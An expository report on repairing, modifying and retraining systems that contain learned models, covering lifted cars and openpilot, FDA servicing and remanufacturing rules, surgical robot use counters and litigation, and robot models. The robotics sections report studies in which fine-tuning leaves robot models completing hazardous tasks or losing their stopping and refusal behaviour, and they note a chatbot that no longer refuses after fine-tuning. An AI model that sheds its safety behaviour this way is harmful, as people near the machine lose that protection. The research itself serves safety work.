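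The geometry suggests that a blanket refusal is often unnecessary. If a three-inch lift raised the camera in the earlier example by 7.6 centimetres and kept it level, the software would estimate the distance to a car 50 metres away as about 47 metres. That is a much smaller error than one degree of tilt causes, and a calibration could correct it by storing the new height. Toyota now provides a procedure for calibrating the radar on lifted versions of its 2025 Tacoma pickup.

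In December 2025 Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the ADAS Functionality and Integrity Act, H.R. 6688, to get such information for other cars. SEMA, the trade association for car accessory makers, backed it. In May 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) put a weaker version into section 221 of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which also contains the reduced REPAIR Act. The table compares section 221 with a draft of the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *ADAS Functionality and Integrity Act* (2025).

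| | December 2025 draft | May 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | NHTSA must publish them within two years | NHTSA must complete a study within 18 months, and may then publish guidelines if they are feasible |
| Calibration procedures | After repair, modification or replacement of a part | After modification or customisation |
| Carmakers' tolerances | A process for giving them to owners and NHTSA within 30 days of a car's release | An optional process for giving modification ranges to NHTSA |
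| Test to confirm a calibration | Yes, for owners and independent shops to use | None |
| Penalties for carmakers | Yes | None |

The loss of the confirming test matters most for ordinary repairs. The test would have let a garage verify that a car still brakes, and given the owner something better than a one-page report. Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* describes the new version as covering calibration after repairs as well as modifications, but the committee's text for section 221 mentions only modification and customisation.

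The committee also changed the definition of driver assistance. The draft included systems that only warn or brake in an emergency. The new version covers a "partially automated driving system", which another section of the bill limits to systems that steer and control speed together while the driver watches the road. If the term means the same in section 221, a car with emergency braking but no such system could fall outside the study. SEMA does not seem to expect this, since SEMA News' *SEMA's Landmark Right-to-Modify Bill Advances to House Floor* lists automatic emergency braking among the technologies that make the measure necessary.

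The committee approved the bill by 48 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Its supporters hoped to pass it as part of a larger bill renewing federal transport programmes, which were due to expire on 30 September. AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov't Funding* reports that the president signed a stopgap law on 2 September extending those programmes until 11 December 2026. Even if the bill passed by then, it would give NHTSA until about the middle of 2030 to publish guidelines, and NHTSA could decide not to publish any.

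### Replacing the driving model with openpilot

Some owners go further than fitting a lift kit and replace the model that drives the car. The best-known replacement is openpilot, free software from the American company comma.ai. The owner mounts a small computer with its own cameras behind the windscreen and connects it to the car's internal network. The openpilot model estimates a path from the camera images. The computer then sends steering commands, and on many cars speed commands, to the same motors and controllers that the carmaker's driver assistance uses.

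Replacing a car's driver assistance with openpilot avoids most of the locks that would stop an outsider from retraining the maker's model. Openpilot sends the car commands in a format it already accepts. Because the owner doesn't install new weights in the car's own computers, those computers have no signature to check. Some newer cars authenticate these commands cryptographically, which generally prevents openpilot from controlling them.

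A runtime monitor on its own microcontroller checks the model's commands before they reach the car. comma.ai's safety documentation sets two main requirements: the driver must be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The monitor therefore limits steering, and typically limits braking to 3.5 m/s² and acceleration to 2 m/s². Retraining the driving model does not change these limits, so a worse model still cannot make the car steer or brake harder than they allow.

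At openpilot's braking limit of 3.5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, about motorway speed, needs 30² ÷ (2 × 3.5), or about 129 metres, to stop. An emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared takes 56 metres. The lower limit prevents a false detection from causing a violent stop, but it also prevents openpilot from making an emergency stop, so the driver or the car's own emergency braking has to do that. On some cars, an experimental mode that gives openpilot control of speed switches off the maker's emergency braking, and the software warns the owner of this.

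The steering limit also leaves the driver little time. comma.ai calculates that a car steering as hard as the limit allows would take 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways. A car in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare, so an inattentive driver might not react before it crossed the line. The monitor also cannot check whether a gentle turn is correct. A model that steers smoothly towards a barrier, or fails to detect a stopped lorry, may stay within every limit. openpilot therefore also uses a camera to monitor the driver and sounds an alert if they look away.

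openpilot's record is encouraging but incomplete. In 2020 the testing organisation Consumer Reports rated it above the systems that came with cars from Tesla, General Motors and others, partly because of how well it monitored the driver. That was a judgement of performance and design, not a crash rate. comma.ai says its users have driven more than 100 million miles with the software, but a mileage total is not a safety record without a reliable count of crashes over the same distance. Many users also send the company driving data, which it can use to find faults and train the next model.

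Anyone can copy the code and change it, including the limits. comma.ai tells developers not to weaken the driver monitoring or the safety checks, and threatens to ban versions that do so from its servers, but it cannot stop owners from running them. A favourable test of the official software is therefore no evidence about an altered copy, even if they look the same on screen.

In October 2016, comma.ai was preparing to sell a finished kit, the comma one, when NHTSA ordered it to provide details of how the product worked and how the company had tested it. NHTSA threatened daily fines if the company didn't answer. George Hotz, comma.ai's founder, cancelled the kit the next day and released the software free, as openpilot, about a month later. comma.ai now sells the computer, and the owner installs openpilot on it.

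NHTSA's questions were reasonable for a company selling a device that steers cars, and they did not ban anything. But as a result, the owner now takes the final step instead of a business, and the make-inoperative rule does not bind owners. The United States does not approve cars or driver assistance before sale, while countries that apply the UN's software update rules check how a carmaker manages its updates. No US standard sets how well an added driving model must perform, so comma.ai wrote the separate limits in openpilot by choice.

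### Who services driverless fleets

Driverless taxis have no driver to correct a bad calibration, but the operator, rather than a private owner, chooses who repairs them. Waymo, the largest American operator, has handed much of the physical work to other companies. In 2024 it announced that Moove, a fleet management company, would look after its cars and depots in Phoenix and later Miami. In 2025 it chose the car rental group Avis Budget for a similar role in Dallas. Uber took on cleaning, repairs and depot operations in Austin and Atlanta.

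Waymo kept responsibility for testing and operating the driving system in these arrangements. The contractors work with Waymo's permission and on its terms, so they are not independent repairers in the usual sense. Their role still shows that a company can let outsiders maintain cars that depend on a learned model without letting them change the model. Waymo can train the contractors, inspect their work and take a car out of service if its sensors give conflicting readings. A carmaker cannot easily do these things with a privately owned car at a local garage.

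This control makes the cars depend on one company. If Waymo stopped supporting the driving system, the depots could still change the tyres and charge the batteries, but they would have no right to maintain the driving software. Owners of Fisker's electric cars faced a milder version of this problem when that company went bankrupt in 2024.

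## Medical devices: servicing, remanufacturing and retraining

Many hospitals employ their own engineers to maintain ventilators, scanners and infusion pumps. Manufacturers' technicians and independent firms also maintain these devices, and all three may work on the same machine during its life.

There is no complete register of independent servicers. The FDA's *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* (2018), which Congress had ordered, estimated that between 16,520 and 20,830 firms serviced medical devices in the United States. The agency found 4,791 firms in a business database, but the database included only 34 (26%) of the 130 servicers the agency knew from other sources. Dividing 4,791 by 26% gives about 18,300. The published range understates the uncertainty from a sample of 130, for which a conventional 95% interval would run from about 14,000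 to 26,000.

To receive federal payments, a hospital must either follow the manufacturer's maintenance recommendations or run a documented alternative programme, in which qualified staff assess the risk of each departure from those recommendations. Hospitals cannot use the alternative for medical lasers or for new equipment without enough maintenance history. These rules apply to an independent servicing firm only through the hospital that hires it.

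### The FDA's search for harm

The FDA searched the adverse-event reports it had posted between March 1992 and June 2017 for any that mentioned work by a third-party servicer. It found 4,301, including 40 deaths, 294 serious injuries and 3,791 malfunctions. It could definitively conclude that servicing had caused or contributed to only three of the deaths. Two of the dead were engineers servicing a CT scanner and an MRI scanner, and the third death followed the incorrect reinstallation of a rail for a patient lift. In a fourth case, the camera of a remanufactured imaging system that lacked FDA clearance or approval fell on a patient and killed them.

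The count of three deaths in 25 years does not establish that independent servicing is safe, because most reports do not record who serviced the device, when, or how anyone tested it afterwards. Servicing errors may have caused some of the other deaths. The reports do not establish that independent servicing is dangerous either, partly because manufacturers, which compete with independents for service work, filed 4,240 of them. The search also left out repairs by manufacturers and hospital staff, so there is no comparison group, and nobody knows how many repairs the independents carried out.

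ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical equipment, searched more than 2.1 million of the FDA's reports from 2006 to 2015. It found 86 (0.004%) that it could attribute to servicing, maintenance or repair, and concluded that neither makers nor third parties had a safety problem. The percentage is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it is a share of all reports rather than of repairs, and it misses any error that nobody recognised.

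The other evidence was even more limited. Of 40 complaints to the FDA about poor servicing, 29 concerned manufacturers and 10 concerned independent servicers, but some were about fees or missing manuals rather than bad work. A search of the medical literature found 502 articles. Only one reported an attempt to measure the consequences of repairs, in this case to powered wheelchairs, and it did not record who had done them.

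The FDA concluded that there was too little evidence to decide whether servicing posed a widespread public health concern that would justify new rules. It found that many manufacturers and third parties service devices well, and it called the continued availability of third-party servicers critical to American health care. It also found that most of the reports and complaints blaming bad servicing for harm to patients actually described remanufacturing, the legal term for work that significantly changes a device.

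### Lighter duties for independents

Manufacturers object that independent servicers have fewer duties to report harm. A manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they recurred. A hospital must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. An independent servicer may report but does not have to. At a workshop in 2016, AdvaMed argued that this gap hides the harm that bad servicing does, and MITA said that incomplete service histories obstruct investigations. In *Third Party Servicing Q and A*, a paper for Vermont's legislature, Tremble (2018) argued that registering with the FDA and reporting data to it would not be prohibitively expensive.

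The FDA replied that a duty to report would probably not produce the missing information. Those who already have the duty under-report, people often fail to recognise that servicing caused a fault, and poor records make the cause hard to trace. The agency instead wanted systematic counts of errors across devices and servicers. It also declined to make servicers register, because a register alone would not measure the quality of their work. This second argument seems weaker, because with a register the agency would at least know how many firms exist and whom to ask for those counts.

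Hospitals and makers also don't have to tell an independent firm when a device it serviced later harms a patient, so the firm may unknowingly repeat a mistake.

Reserving the work for manufacturers would avoid some of these problems, but ECRI's David Jamison estimated that it could more than double the cost of servicing equipment, according to 24x7's *ECRI Institute Research Underpins FDA Medical Device Servicing Report*. ECRI had supplied evidence for the FDA's study, and Jamison was defending its conclusion, which he shared. When the FDA published new guidance in 2024, it still generally did not enforce its device rules against independents that only service devices, as Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024) explains.

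### How the FDA separates servicing from remanufacturing

The FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) is meant to help repairers decide whether a job is servicing or remanufacturing. The guidance is not binding, but remanufacturers' duties are. In the FDA webinar transcribed in *Final Guidance* (2024), agency adviser Frances Wilder explains the procedure for deciding.

A repairer first asks whether the work changes the device's intended use, for example by making a single-use device reusable. For work on a part or material, the repairer then follows a flowchart with three questions:

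1. Does the work add, remove or change anything that touches body tissue, either directly or through a fluid or gas?
2. Does it add or remove a part or material, or change its dimensions or performance?
3. Does it create a new risk, alter a known one, or change the specifications in some other way?

After each "yes", the repairer assesses whether the device's performance or safety specifications have changed significantly. If they have, the work is likely remanufacturing. If not, the repairer moves to the next question. Improvements count as changes, and the repairer must assess small changes both individually and together.

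Wilder's example is an endoscope with a cracked lens. A repairer fits a lens from another of the maker's models, using the maker's glue. Both touch tissue, so the answer to the first question is yes. But the materials are the same, and tests confirm that the hospital's usual cleaning still works, so there is no significant change in this respect. The second question is harder because the new lens performs better optically than the old one. The repairer has to compare the repaired endoscope with the maker's specifications, and cannot dismiss the difference just because the picture is clearer.

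The repairer should record the decision and the reasons for it. Anyone who remanufactures a device takes on a manufacturer's duties. They must register with the FDA, list the device, report adverse events, meet the rules on labelling and quality management, and obtain clearance or approval where the law requires it. The FDA's *Remanufacturing and Servicing Medical Devices* lists the Quality Management System Regulation among the rules the agency enforces. This regulation took effect in February 2026 and is based on the international standard ISO 13485. Some independent repairers already follow that standard voluntarily, so the change may make it slightly easier for them to become remanufacturers.

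Some remanufacturing is accidental, because a repairer without the specifications cannot know whether the repaired device meets them. The FDA therefore encourages but does not require makers to publish the main specifications, routine tests with pass criteria, error codes, and the software's version number and release date.

### Three software jobs

The FDA says the flowchart does not apply to software because a software change can significantly affect a program's structure and requirements, and because traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure. It considers many software changes likely to be remanufacturing, but lists some that are not. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes guidance on remanufacturing vs servicing* points out that the guidance gives only three software examples of remanufacturing, which leaves the boundary unclear in some cases.

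If a disk failure damages the files of a program that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays, a hospital engineer who reinstalls the approved version is very probably servicing the device. Emergo by UL's *US FDA publishes draft guidance distinguishing between servicing and remanufacturing devices* lists reinstallation among the activities that the 2021 draft usually treated as servicing, along with diagnostics, backups and manufacturer updates. The FDA says it made no substantive policy changes in the final guidance. The engineer still has to restore the right version and any local settings. If the hospital had set the program to flag images scoring above 0.5 and the reinstalled copy defaults to 0.7, radiologists will see fewer warnings even though the model's weights are correct.

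How a security patch is treated depends on who authorised it. JD Supra reports that the draft's list covered cybersecurity updates authorised by the maker. An engineer who writes a patch, or installs an operating-system update that the maker has not approved, cannot rely on that exception. The hospital would need to justify its decision that the change leaves the device's performance and safety unchanged. Waiting for the maker is also risky, because attackers may already know about the weakness. Emergo by UL's list includes switching Wi-Fi and Bluetooth on or off, so an engineer can disconnect some devices in the meantime if staff can work without the connection.

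Retraining the X-ray model is the clearest of the three. New weights change which images the program flags, and even a better detection rate counts as a change. A hospital that retrained the model for its own patients would probably be remanufacturing it. None of the listed exceptions covers weights trained by an outsider. If the hospital argued that retraining only restored the model's specified accuracy, it would also need evidence that nothing else about the model's performance had changed.

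### Use counters on surgical robots

The boundary between repair and modification also depends on limits that manufacturers set, and one such limit has led to years of litigation. Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci, a robot whose arms a surgeon controls from a console. The arms hold detachable instruments called EndoWrists, each with a counter typically set to ten. The count drops by one with every activation, however long or demanding the use, and the instrument stops working when the count reaches zero.

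Intuitive says it introduced the counter because of engineering limits and patient safety. The federal appeals court opinion in *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Koh, 2026) also describes a founding business plan that aimed for recurring revenue from instruments whose reuse the company would limit. Intuitive's marketing department set the target number of uses, and the company tested safety only up to that number, so the tests support ten uses but are not evidence that an eleventh would be dangerous.

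Another company, Rebotix, found a way to reset the counter. It tested a sample of instruments through 29 uses and a smaller sample through more than 50, and reported no material deterioration. How much this proves depends on sample size. If 30 instruments all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 300 instruments, the same calculation gives 1%.

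In June 2019 a family-run repair firm, Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), began selling the reset together with inspection and cleaning, at 40% below the price of a new instrument. About six hospitals used the service over six months. The instruments performed as expected, with no evidence of patient harm, though that record is too short to rule out a rare fault. Intuitive then wrote to the hospitals, saying that they were in breach of contract and that it might stop servicing their robots, and all of them stopped using SIS.

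Resetting the counter looks more like modification than repair, because it gives the instrument a longer life than its maker specified. It probably also counts as remanufacturing, so the FDA would have a say in it as well as Intuitive. In 2022 the agency cleared a company called Iconocare to sell da Vinci scissors with a reset counter.

SIS sued Intuitive under competition law in 2021. At the end of a three-week trial in January 2025, the judge decided to tell the jury that SIS had to prove several further points, including that hospitals did not generally know about the restrictions when they bought the robot and could not accurately forecast its lifetime cost. SIS had no evidence on these points and accepted judgment against it so it could appeal.

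On 13 August 2026 the appeals court reversed that judgment. The extra requirements come from *Kodak* and later cases, in which the maker faced competition for the original product. With such competition, a buyer who knows repairs will be expensive can choose another brand, which limits what the maker can charge. SIS had presented evidence that Intuitive held more than 99% of the American market for this type of surgical robot. On that evidence, even a hospital that knew exactly what instruments would cost would have had almost no other supplier to choose.

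The court also held that a jury could reasonably find that Intuitive's process for approving outside repairs was illusory. Intuitive's president had testified that there was no established process for EndoWrist repairs before November 2022. Intuitive pointed out that it had approved dozens of outside products and services, and that neither Rebotix nor SIS had answered its request for clinical proof of safety. SIS said the approved products were items such as detergents and instrument trays. The case now returns to the lower court, and SIS has yet to prove that Intuitive broke the law.

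The FTC filed a brief in the appeal (FTC, 2025) and later joined SIS in urging the court to revive the case, according to Law360's *Robo-Surgery Co., FTC Urge 9th Circ. To Revive Antitrust Case*. The Washington Legal Foundation, which sided with Intuitive, called the ruling a setback in *SIS v. Intuitive Surgical Inc* (2026) and warned that SIS's theory would harm innovation. Other supporters of Intuitive had argued that the controls protect patients, but the court expressed no view on this because neither party had raised it in the appeal.

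Law360's *Intuitive Surgical Strikes $450M Deal In Robot Antitrust Suit* reports that in October 2026 Intuitive announced a $450 million settlement of a separate class action brought by hospitals, and that a judge must still approve it. This settlement also leaves the safety question unresolved.

In May 2026, Intuitive (2026) announced that it had raised the use limit on five of its six force-sensing instruments from six to 15, and that it expected to extend the life of other instruments in 2027. It credits better design and rigorous testing for the planned extensions, so the new limits do not show that older instruments could safely have lasted longer. The company is also strengthening the encryption on its instruments, which may make use counters harder to reset. It expects force readings to help automate instrument control one day, in which case a worn instrument could give false readings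 to the robot's software as well as to the surgeon.

### Why a model can fail at a new hospital

A diagnostic model can perform badly on its first day in a new hospital, whereas an instrument wears out with use. The hospital's scanners may produce slightly different images from those in the training data, its patients may be older or sicker, and its doctors may record diagnoses differently. Any of these differences can mean that a pattern the model learned no longer holds.

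In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health, then tested it on new images from both and on images from Indiana University. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.931 on new images from the two training institutions and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

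Part of the higher score came from the difference in pneumonia rates between the two sources, rather than from signs of disease in the lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A rule based only on an image's source would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. A model can learn something close to that rule, since networks that the researchers trained to identify the institution from the image were right more than 99.9% of the time. The rule doesn't help at a third hospital, where every image comes from the same place.

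A sound model can also be less useful where a disease is less common. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. Where 34% of patients have pneumonia, about 82% of its alarms are right. Where only 1% have it, about 8% are right, and staff may start to ignore the alarms.

Epic, which sells electronic health records, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At the alert threshold they tested, it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. The news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that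 hospitals train it on their own data before using it.

### What local retraining gains and loses

Epic's recommendation has some experimental support. In *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (2022), Yang, Soltan and Clifton tested three ways of moving a model that screened emergency patients for COVID-19 between British hospital groups: using it unchanged, adjusting only the score at which it raised an alarm, and training it further on local patients. Further training worked best, with average AUCs between 0.870 and 0.925. All three methods did well at ruling out the disease, so a hospital that needed only that might have gained little from retraining. Adjusting the alarm score is also easier to check and reverse, because it doesn't change the model's weights.

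Retraining a model to work better at one hospital can make it work worse at another. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion*, fine-tuned imaging models on data from a new institution and found that the models then performed worse at the original one. The researchers reduced this decline by limiting changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier data and by adjusting how the network normalises its inputs. The decline may not matter to a hospital that uses the model only on its own patients, but a group of hospitals that retrains a shared model on data from its largest member could make it worse for the others.

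The same thing can happen to a group of patients within one hospital. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a disease, 900 scanned in the radiology department and 100 scanned in bed with a portable machine:

| | Old model detects | Retrained model detects |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology department (900) | 765 (85%) | 828 (92%) |
| Portable machine (100) | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| All patients (1,000) | 845 (84.5%) | 888 (88.8%) |

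An engineer who looked only at the bottom row would approve the retrained model because it finds 43 more cases overall, even though it misses twice as many of the patients who were too ill to leave their beds.

This table is invented, but averages do hide such gaps in real diagnostic models. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model that detected collapsed lungs with an overall AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, which treats the condition, but only 0.77 for those without one, who most needed a diagnosis. The researchers had not retrained the model for a new hospital, so the study does not show how often local retraining creates such gaps. However, a hospital that retrained a model on its own treated patients could easily reinforce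 the same mistake.

A single hospital may struggle to detect the damage even if it tests for it. If it has 50 test patients from a small group and the model detects 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so a fall to 70% could be due to chance. A maker that collects data from many hospitals can test the model on thousands of patients from the same group, although its results may not hold for one hospital's scanners.

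### Predetermined change control plans

Until recently, a maker that wanted to retrain an approved model often had to ask the FDA for permission each time. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which lets the agency approve a set of future changes in advance. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan has three parts, which a maker of the X-ray program might fill in as follows.

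1. **The changes allowed.** The maker describes each planned change and its limits. It might propose to retrain the model on images from new types of scanner, while keeping the same disease, the same adult patients and the same role for the radiologist. It must also state whether an update will go to every hospital or differ between sites.
2. **The test protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, keep test images separate from training images, retrain the model and judge the result. It might require the new version to detect at least 85% of cases overall, and to lose no more than two percentage points in any listed group of patients. The protocol also covers how the maker will release the update, inform users and monitor performance afterwards.
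3. **The impact assessment.** The maker compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests control those risks. It also considers what happens when several changes build on one another.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once it authorises both, the maker can release an update without a new application if the update stays within the plan and passes every test. Under the limits above, the retrained model in the table would fail, because detection among patients with portable scans fell by 20 points. If the maker had not listed those patients as a group, the same model could pass on its other results. A change outside the plan, such as reading children's X-rays, would generally need a new application.

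The maker holds the plan because the plan is part of its application to sell the device. This is also practical, because the maker has the weights and the original training data, already runs a quality system, and receives complaints from every hospital that uses the product. A hospital that wanted its own plan would have to apply to the FDA as a manufacturer, and would probably need the maker's cooperation to access the model.

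A plan may still allow the maker to retrain a model for each site. When a hospital engineer installs such an update, the work should count as servicing, because the maker has authorised the software. The hospital would get a model suited to its patients without taking on a manufacturer's duties. But makers are not obliged to offer this, and they may decide that a hospital with unusual scanners is not worth the expense. If the maker goes out of business, nobody is left to carry out the plan.

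These rules do not cover some hospital software. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on programs that advise clinicians and now leaves more of them unregulated. Programs that analyse medical images are still regulated as devices. A hospital could therefore need FDA clearance to retrain an X-ray model but not to retrain some models that recommend treatments, even where a wrong recommendation would be as harmful as a misread X-ray.

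### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recall records offer some evidence of how the makers' own models perform after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, followed by loss or delay of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

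These figures do not measure how often learned models fail. A recall may concern a cable or an ordinary software fault in a product that also contains a model, and one device can have several recalls. A device that has never been recalled may still have an undetected fault, particularly if it fails only for a small group of patients. Because makers file most recalls about products as they sold them, the figures contain almost no information about models that hospitals have retrained.

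The early recalls weaken the case for trusting a model simply because its maker trained it and a regulator authorised it. They also suggest that a hospital should test a new model on its own patients before relying on it, and again after each update. The test needs only the model's outputs and a set of local cases with confirmed diagnoses, so a hospital can run it without accessing the weights or becoming a remanufacturer.

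## Robots: reprogramming machines that work near people

Unlike medical device makers, who normally sell a finished product and decide what it does, industrial robot makers often sell an arm that does nothing until another company gives it a tool and a task. Third parties have therefore been modifying robots for decades with the makers' consent. The safety rules they work under assume that a person wrote the robot's program.

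### The integrator and the work cell

The integrator is the company that turns a robot arm into a working machine. It is often a separate specialist, but it may be the arm's manufacturer or the factory that bought the arm. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets out manufacturers' duties in Part 1 and integrators' duties in Part 2 (RoboticsTomorrow, *Updated ISO 10218*, 2025).

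ISO (2025), which publishes the standard, describes the robot alone as partly completed machinery. The complete machine, or application, also includes the tool, the workpieces, the supporting equipment and the task program. IDEC, which makes industrial safety components, notes that only an application can now count as collaborative, meaning suitable for work beside people. Even an arm that moves gently may be dangerous if its tool is a knife rather than a foam pad.

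Before the robot starts work, the integrator assesses who could get near it and how it could hurt them, then chooses safeguards such as fences, emergency stops and limits on speed and force. A safety controller enforces the limits separately from the task program. For example, the limit might be 0.5 metres per second whenever a scanner detects someone nearby. If a technician programs the arm to move at 2 metres per second, the safety controller stops it as soon as it exceeds the limit while someone is nearby. The technician can therefore change the position of a weld without touching the safety settings, but a new tool or layout requires a new assessment because the old limits may no longer be enough.

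The 2025 edition requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The earlier rules generally held safety functions to the same reliability standard, performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Part 2 now assigns a level to each function, according to the machinery safety firm IBF Solutions. The EU recognised the new edition as a harmonised standard in September 2026, so companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

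### Learned models as task programs

A conventional task program is a list of positions and speeds, so an integrator can run it slowly and watch the whole path. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is instead trained to turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bottle on the rack", into movements. If somebody moves the bottle, the arm takes a different path. The integrator cannot watch every path in advance and has to assume that the arm may do anything the safety controller allows.

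That assumption works for harms that a limit on speed, force or position can prevent. It works less well when the harm depends on the task, since even within those limits a robot can mix two cleaning products into a poisonous gas. Preventing this requires something that recognises the hazard, and a learned recogniser is hard to certify. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one robot running continuously.

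Fine-tuning is also a normal part of setting up such a robot. A general model often does poorly with an unfamiliar arm or workplace, so the user records demonstrations of the task, for example by steering the arm remotely, and trains the model further on them. OpenVLA, π0 and GR00T, three widely used models, have published weights that outsiders can train in this way. Outsiders are meant to retrain these models for their own use, which would be exceptional for a car or a scanner.

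### Refusing and stopping

Few published experiments directly measure whether fine-tuning removes a robot's safety behaviour, partly because many current models have little to begin with. The nearest evidence on refusal comes from *HazardArena*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026). They paired harmless tasks with hazardous ones that need the same movements, such as handing a baby a toy and handing it a knife. In simulation, they fine-tuned four models on 1,000 demonstrations of harmless tasks and tested them on both kinds. They then made the same comparison with π0 on a real arm, using a soft mannequin as the baby. The table shows how often the real arm completed each task.

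| Task | Harmless version, trained on harmless tasks only | Hazardous version, same training | Harmless version, refusals added to training | Hazardous version, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
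| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

After training on harmless tasks alone, the arm was almost as good at hazardous tasks as at harmless ones. This does not show that it had lost an earlier tendency to refuse. In simulation, the models rarely completed hazardous tasks early in training, but they were also worse at harmless ones, so they were probably just clumsy. Clumsiness can also hide danger after training. The fully trained π0 completed 33% of hazardous tasks in simulation but came close to completing 61%.

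The added refusals were demonstrations in which the arm approached the hazard and then returned to rest. They worked well on the hazards tested, but most of the remaining failures in simulation involved pairs whose safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike. Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the robot's model unchanged and having a separate vision-language model screen its tasks. It caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but missed every threat to property, such as throwing away a ring.

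In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm start a forbidden task, then handed control to a retrained model partway through to see whether it would stop. Further training on permitted tasks alone made almost no difference. The arm finished the task in 99.7% of attempts in one set of tests and 100% in another, compared with 100% in both before the training.

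Liu and colleagues then trained the model to hold still during the forbidden task while also practising the permitted ones. This cut completions of the forbidden task to an average of 1.3% across three sets of tests, and the arm dropped nothing. Success at permitted tasks fell by one to two percentage points in the two sets with a direct comparison. Some other methods produced models that would not start to turn on a stove but always finished doing so when they took over midway, a fault that tests run only from the start would have missed. The researchers used only tasks in which holding still was safe, but an arm that has trapped somebody's hand should release it.

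Targeted training can also teach a model to respond to spoken commands. In *VITA-E* (2025), a model responded correctly to none of the emergency stop requests before fine-tuning and to all of them afterwards. A later user who fine-tunes that model for another task could weaken this response, so the spoken command is no substitute for a stop button on a separate circuit.

### Avoiding collisions

Researchers often test robot models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Objects rarely get in the arm's way in these tasks, as *VLSA* (2025) points out, so a high score is little evidence that a model avoids collisions. *VLSA* therefore introduced SafeLIBERO, a version with obstacles. *SafeDojo* (2026) used it to test a version of OpenVLA with the obstacles arranged differently than in training. Across 16 tasks, the share of attempts without a collision ranged from 38% to 96% and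 averaged about 71%. In the worst task, the arm succeeded in 66% of attempts but succeeded without a collision in only 32%.

More varied training data seems to help but not to solve the problem. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations and found that more variety led to safer movements, but the models still often failed at their tasks. *VLPSA* (2026) argues that training on scenes with obstacles cannot guarantee safety, because safety declines when the obstacles move or have unfamiliar shapes.

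A model may also detect a danger without acting on it. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tested three fine-tuned robot models on video frames of household accidents unfolding. Two of them, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA, tended to choose movements towards the danger. As the accident approached, the parts that process images and language reacted more strongly than the parts that generate movement. This resembles Guo and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned chatbot can still recognise a harmful request but no longer refuse it. However, ordinary motion and changes in appearance accounted for about two-thirds of the robot models' reaction.

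### What robots forget

Experiments on forgetting give only indirect evidence, because they measure whether a robot keeps its skills, not its safety behaviour. In *RECALL* (2026), a model trained only on newly collected data succeeded at 56.4% of the tasks it had previously done well, while one also trained on old data succeeded at 95.6%. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also reports severe forgetting with demonstrations from real robots.

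The training method also matters. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that large pretrained models forgot little when they learned new tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). This is encouraging, but people near a robot that learns this way need protection from its errors.

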